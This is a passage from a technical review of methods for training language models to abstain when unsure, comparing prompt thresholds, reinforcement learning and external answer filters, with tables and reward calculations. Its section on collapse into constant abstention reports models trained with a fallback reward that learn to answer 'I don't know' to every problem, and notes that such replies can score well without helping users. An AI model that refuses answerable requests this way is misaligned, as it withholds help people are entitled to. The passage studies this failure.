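Supervised fine-tuning is the oldest of these training methods. In 2024, Hanning Zhang and colleagues published R-Tuning, which bases training examples on the apparent limits of a model's knowledge and trains the model to express uncertainty beyond them. The examples have to be specific to each model, because different models may know different facts.

Later methods use reinforcement learning with three outcomes: right answers, abstentions and errors. TruthRL gives each a different reward and uses a second model to judge correctness. Its rewards are fixed, so it trains one level of caution.

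Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training with an external filter in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and factual questions. For a threshold t, the reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the penalty rule with every score divided by 1 + L. They trained the model on TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

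The simple filter used 500 graded answers to convert P(True), much as Moon's did. Terven and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. This copy served as an answer selector, and the model that wrote the answers was unchanged. Neither the model nor the selector had trained on NQ-Open. The next table gives averages over the two test thresholds.

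| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Answers wrong | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
| Simple filter | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |

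The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. At t = 0.85, the simple filter accepted two of 2,000 answers, while the selector accepted about 21%, of which 89% were correct. On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

The reinforcement-learning results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell whether any of their changes helped. Even in the best version, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2 points. Coverage fell about as much in a version whose reward ignored the threshold.

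One explanation is that the training software compares the reward for each reply with the average for the other replies to the same question. Suppose the model gives eight answers, three of them right, and never abstains. If the threshold is t, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − t, and the other seven replies average 2/7 − t. The difference is 5/7 whatever t is, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that question. It can learn about the threshold only when some of its replies are abstentions.

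The study graded replies by exact match with a list of accepted answers. A check of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the TriviaQA result, but the errors could also have affected the training.

Moon used supervised training to try to make OLMo 3 7B answer only when its converted P(True) was above a threshold stated in the prompt, either t = 0.5 or t = 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. At t = 0.75, it answered 1% and withheld about 94% of the right answers whose estimated probability was above 75%.

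Training at four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and contradictory decisions almost disappeared. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at t = 0.75 made this model answer 93% of the questions, so it had learned to abstain only in response to one wording of the prompt. Moon ran this version only once. A single run of his first method on Qwen2.5-7B did score above zero at the unfamiliar threshold of 0.75, so the poor result for OLMo 3 may not apply to other models.

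### Collapse into constant abstention

A reward for abstaining can also teach a model to stop answering. Arora and colleagues gave 1 point for a success, c points for a fallback such as "I don't know" and 0 for an error. With standard reinforcement learning and c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

A small example shows why it can get stuck. Suppose a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time. With c = 0.4, its average reward is 0.402. The push towards success is its probability times its advantage over that average:

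0.01 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.006.

Success would earn far more than falling back, but the model tries so rarely that training barely encourages it.

GracefulRL, the method that Arora and colleagues propose, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm makes a rare success count for much more. In the example, it makes the push towards success a hundred times stronger, at about 0.59. Training can use this push only when at least one sampled reply succeeds.

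This new objective no longer matches the threshold rule exactly. If a model's attempts at a problem succeed with probability p, the objective is highest when it attempts the problem every time if p is at least c, and otherwise in a share of replies equal to

(1 − c)/(1 − p).

With c = 0.8 and p = 10%, the model attempts an answer in 22% of replies, whereas under the threshold rule it would always fall back. The extra attempts give the model continued practice but also produce errors.

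Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. At c = 0.8, for example, the instruction was to be quite careful and avoid guessing. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the error rate was 79.1% with the instruction to always answer and 8.9% at the most cautious setting, while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting.

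This is an excellent tradeoff for most users, but the cautious setting is still less cautious than c = 0.8 requires. The always-answer setting succeeded on at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one succeeded on at most 17.8%. At most two thirds of its answers were therefore right, below the 80% above which answering scores better than abstaining. Under the original three-outcome reward, it would have scored higher by never answering. It outscores constant abstention only if the penalty for an error is less than about 2 points.

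The method also worked in Minesweeper, where a fallback means avoiding every mine but not finishing the board. Compared with training that rewarded only success, the method with c = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. Standard reinforcement learning with the same fallback reward collapsed again and never finished a board. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely may have kept the model in positions where it could still win.

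Tying the fallback reward to the model's current success rate can cause the opposite problem. In mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to fall back about 30% of the time, then abruptly stopped falling back. A developer would have to watch for both problems throughout training.

### Does the training carry over to unanswerable and ambiguous requests?

Arora and colleagues tested their model, which they had trained only on mathematics, on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. Qwen's own instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.59. Their model's tendency to abstain therefore carried over, at least in part, to subjects other than mathematics.

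The gain is less impressive when compared with a model that always abstains. About 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so that model would score an F1 of 0.62 over the whole set. The comparison is approximate because the published figures average the F1 scores of 20 smaller sets. Still, most of the rise could come from abstaining more often on all questions, answerable or not, and balanced accuracy would show whether it did.

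AbstentionBench also counts an abstention as wrong if the question has an answer, even when the model couldn't have found it. That is unfair to a model trained to abstain on problems too hard for it. The graders also differed, since software searched the trained model's replies for the exact words "I don't know", while a language model judged the other model's replies.

A reply to an ambiguous request can score well without helping the user. The trained model's only fallback is "I don't know", which earns full credit even on a question with several readings, where it helps the user least. GRACE at least trains a reply that fits the problem, since it rewards a model for reporting that its documents lack the evidence. Arora and colleagues' method could in principle treat a clarifying question as a fallback, but they didn't test this, and someone would have to decide when to reward one.

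### In the prompt, in the training or outside the model?

A threshold in the prompt is the easiest option to change and needs no graded answers, but it mostly doesn't work in small open models and works only partly in frontier models. An operator who can't do anything else may get more from testing several wordings than from adjusting the threshold. Moon chose the best of three policies (the rule alone, the rule with "I abstain", and constant abstention) by their TriviaQA scores and then used it on PopQA. This did better than the external threshold converted on TriviaQA at t = 0.75, but worse at t = 0.5.

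Training can build a level of caution into a model, which suits an operator for whom the consequences of errors don't change much. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi, Wang and Li in which a single model trained to respond to different penalties for errors did so only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an external threshold when penalties were high, but every change of penalty then requires another model.

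An external threshold is the easiest to control when the penalty changes but the questions stay similar. It requires an extra query for each answer and graded examples of the kind of question users will ask. In Moon's test with OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, conversion scored below always abstaining with 100 graded answers, slightly above it with 200, and only a little higher with 2,540. If users started asking about new subjects, the operator would have to grade a new sample.

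A filter on finished answers is less useful when a model acts in steps. In Minesweeper, revealing a mine ends the game, so a filter would have to check each move before the model makes it. Arora and colleagues instead train the model to make that decision itself as it plays.
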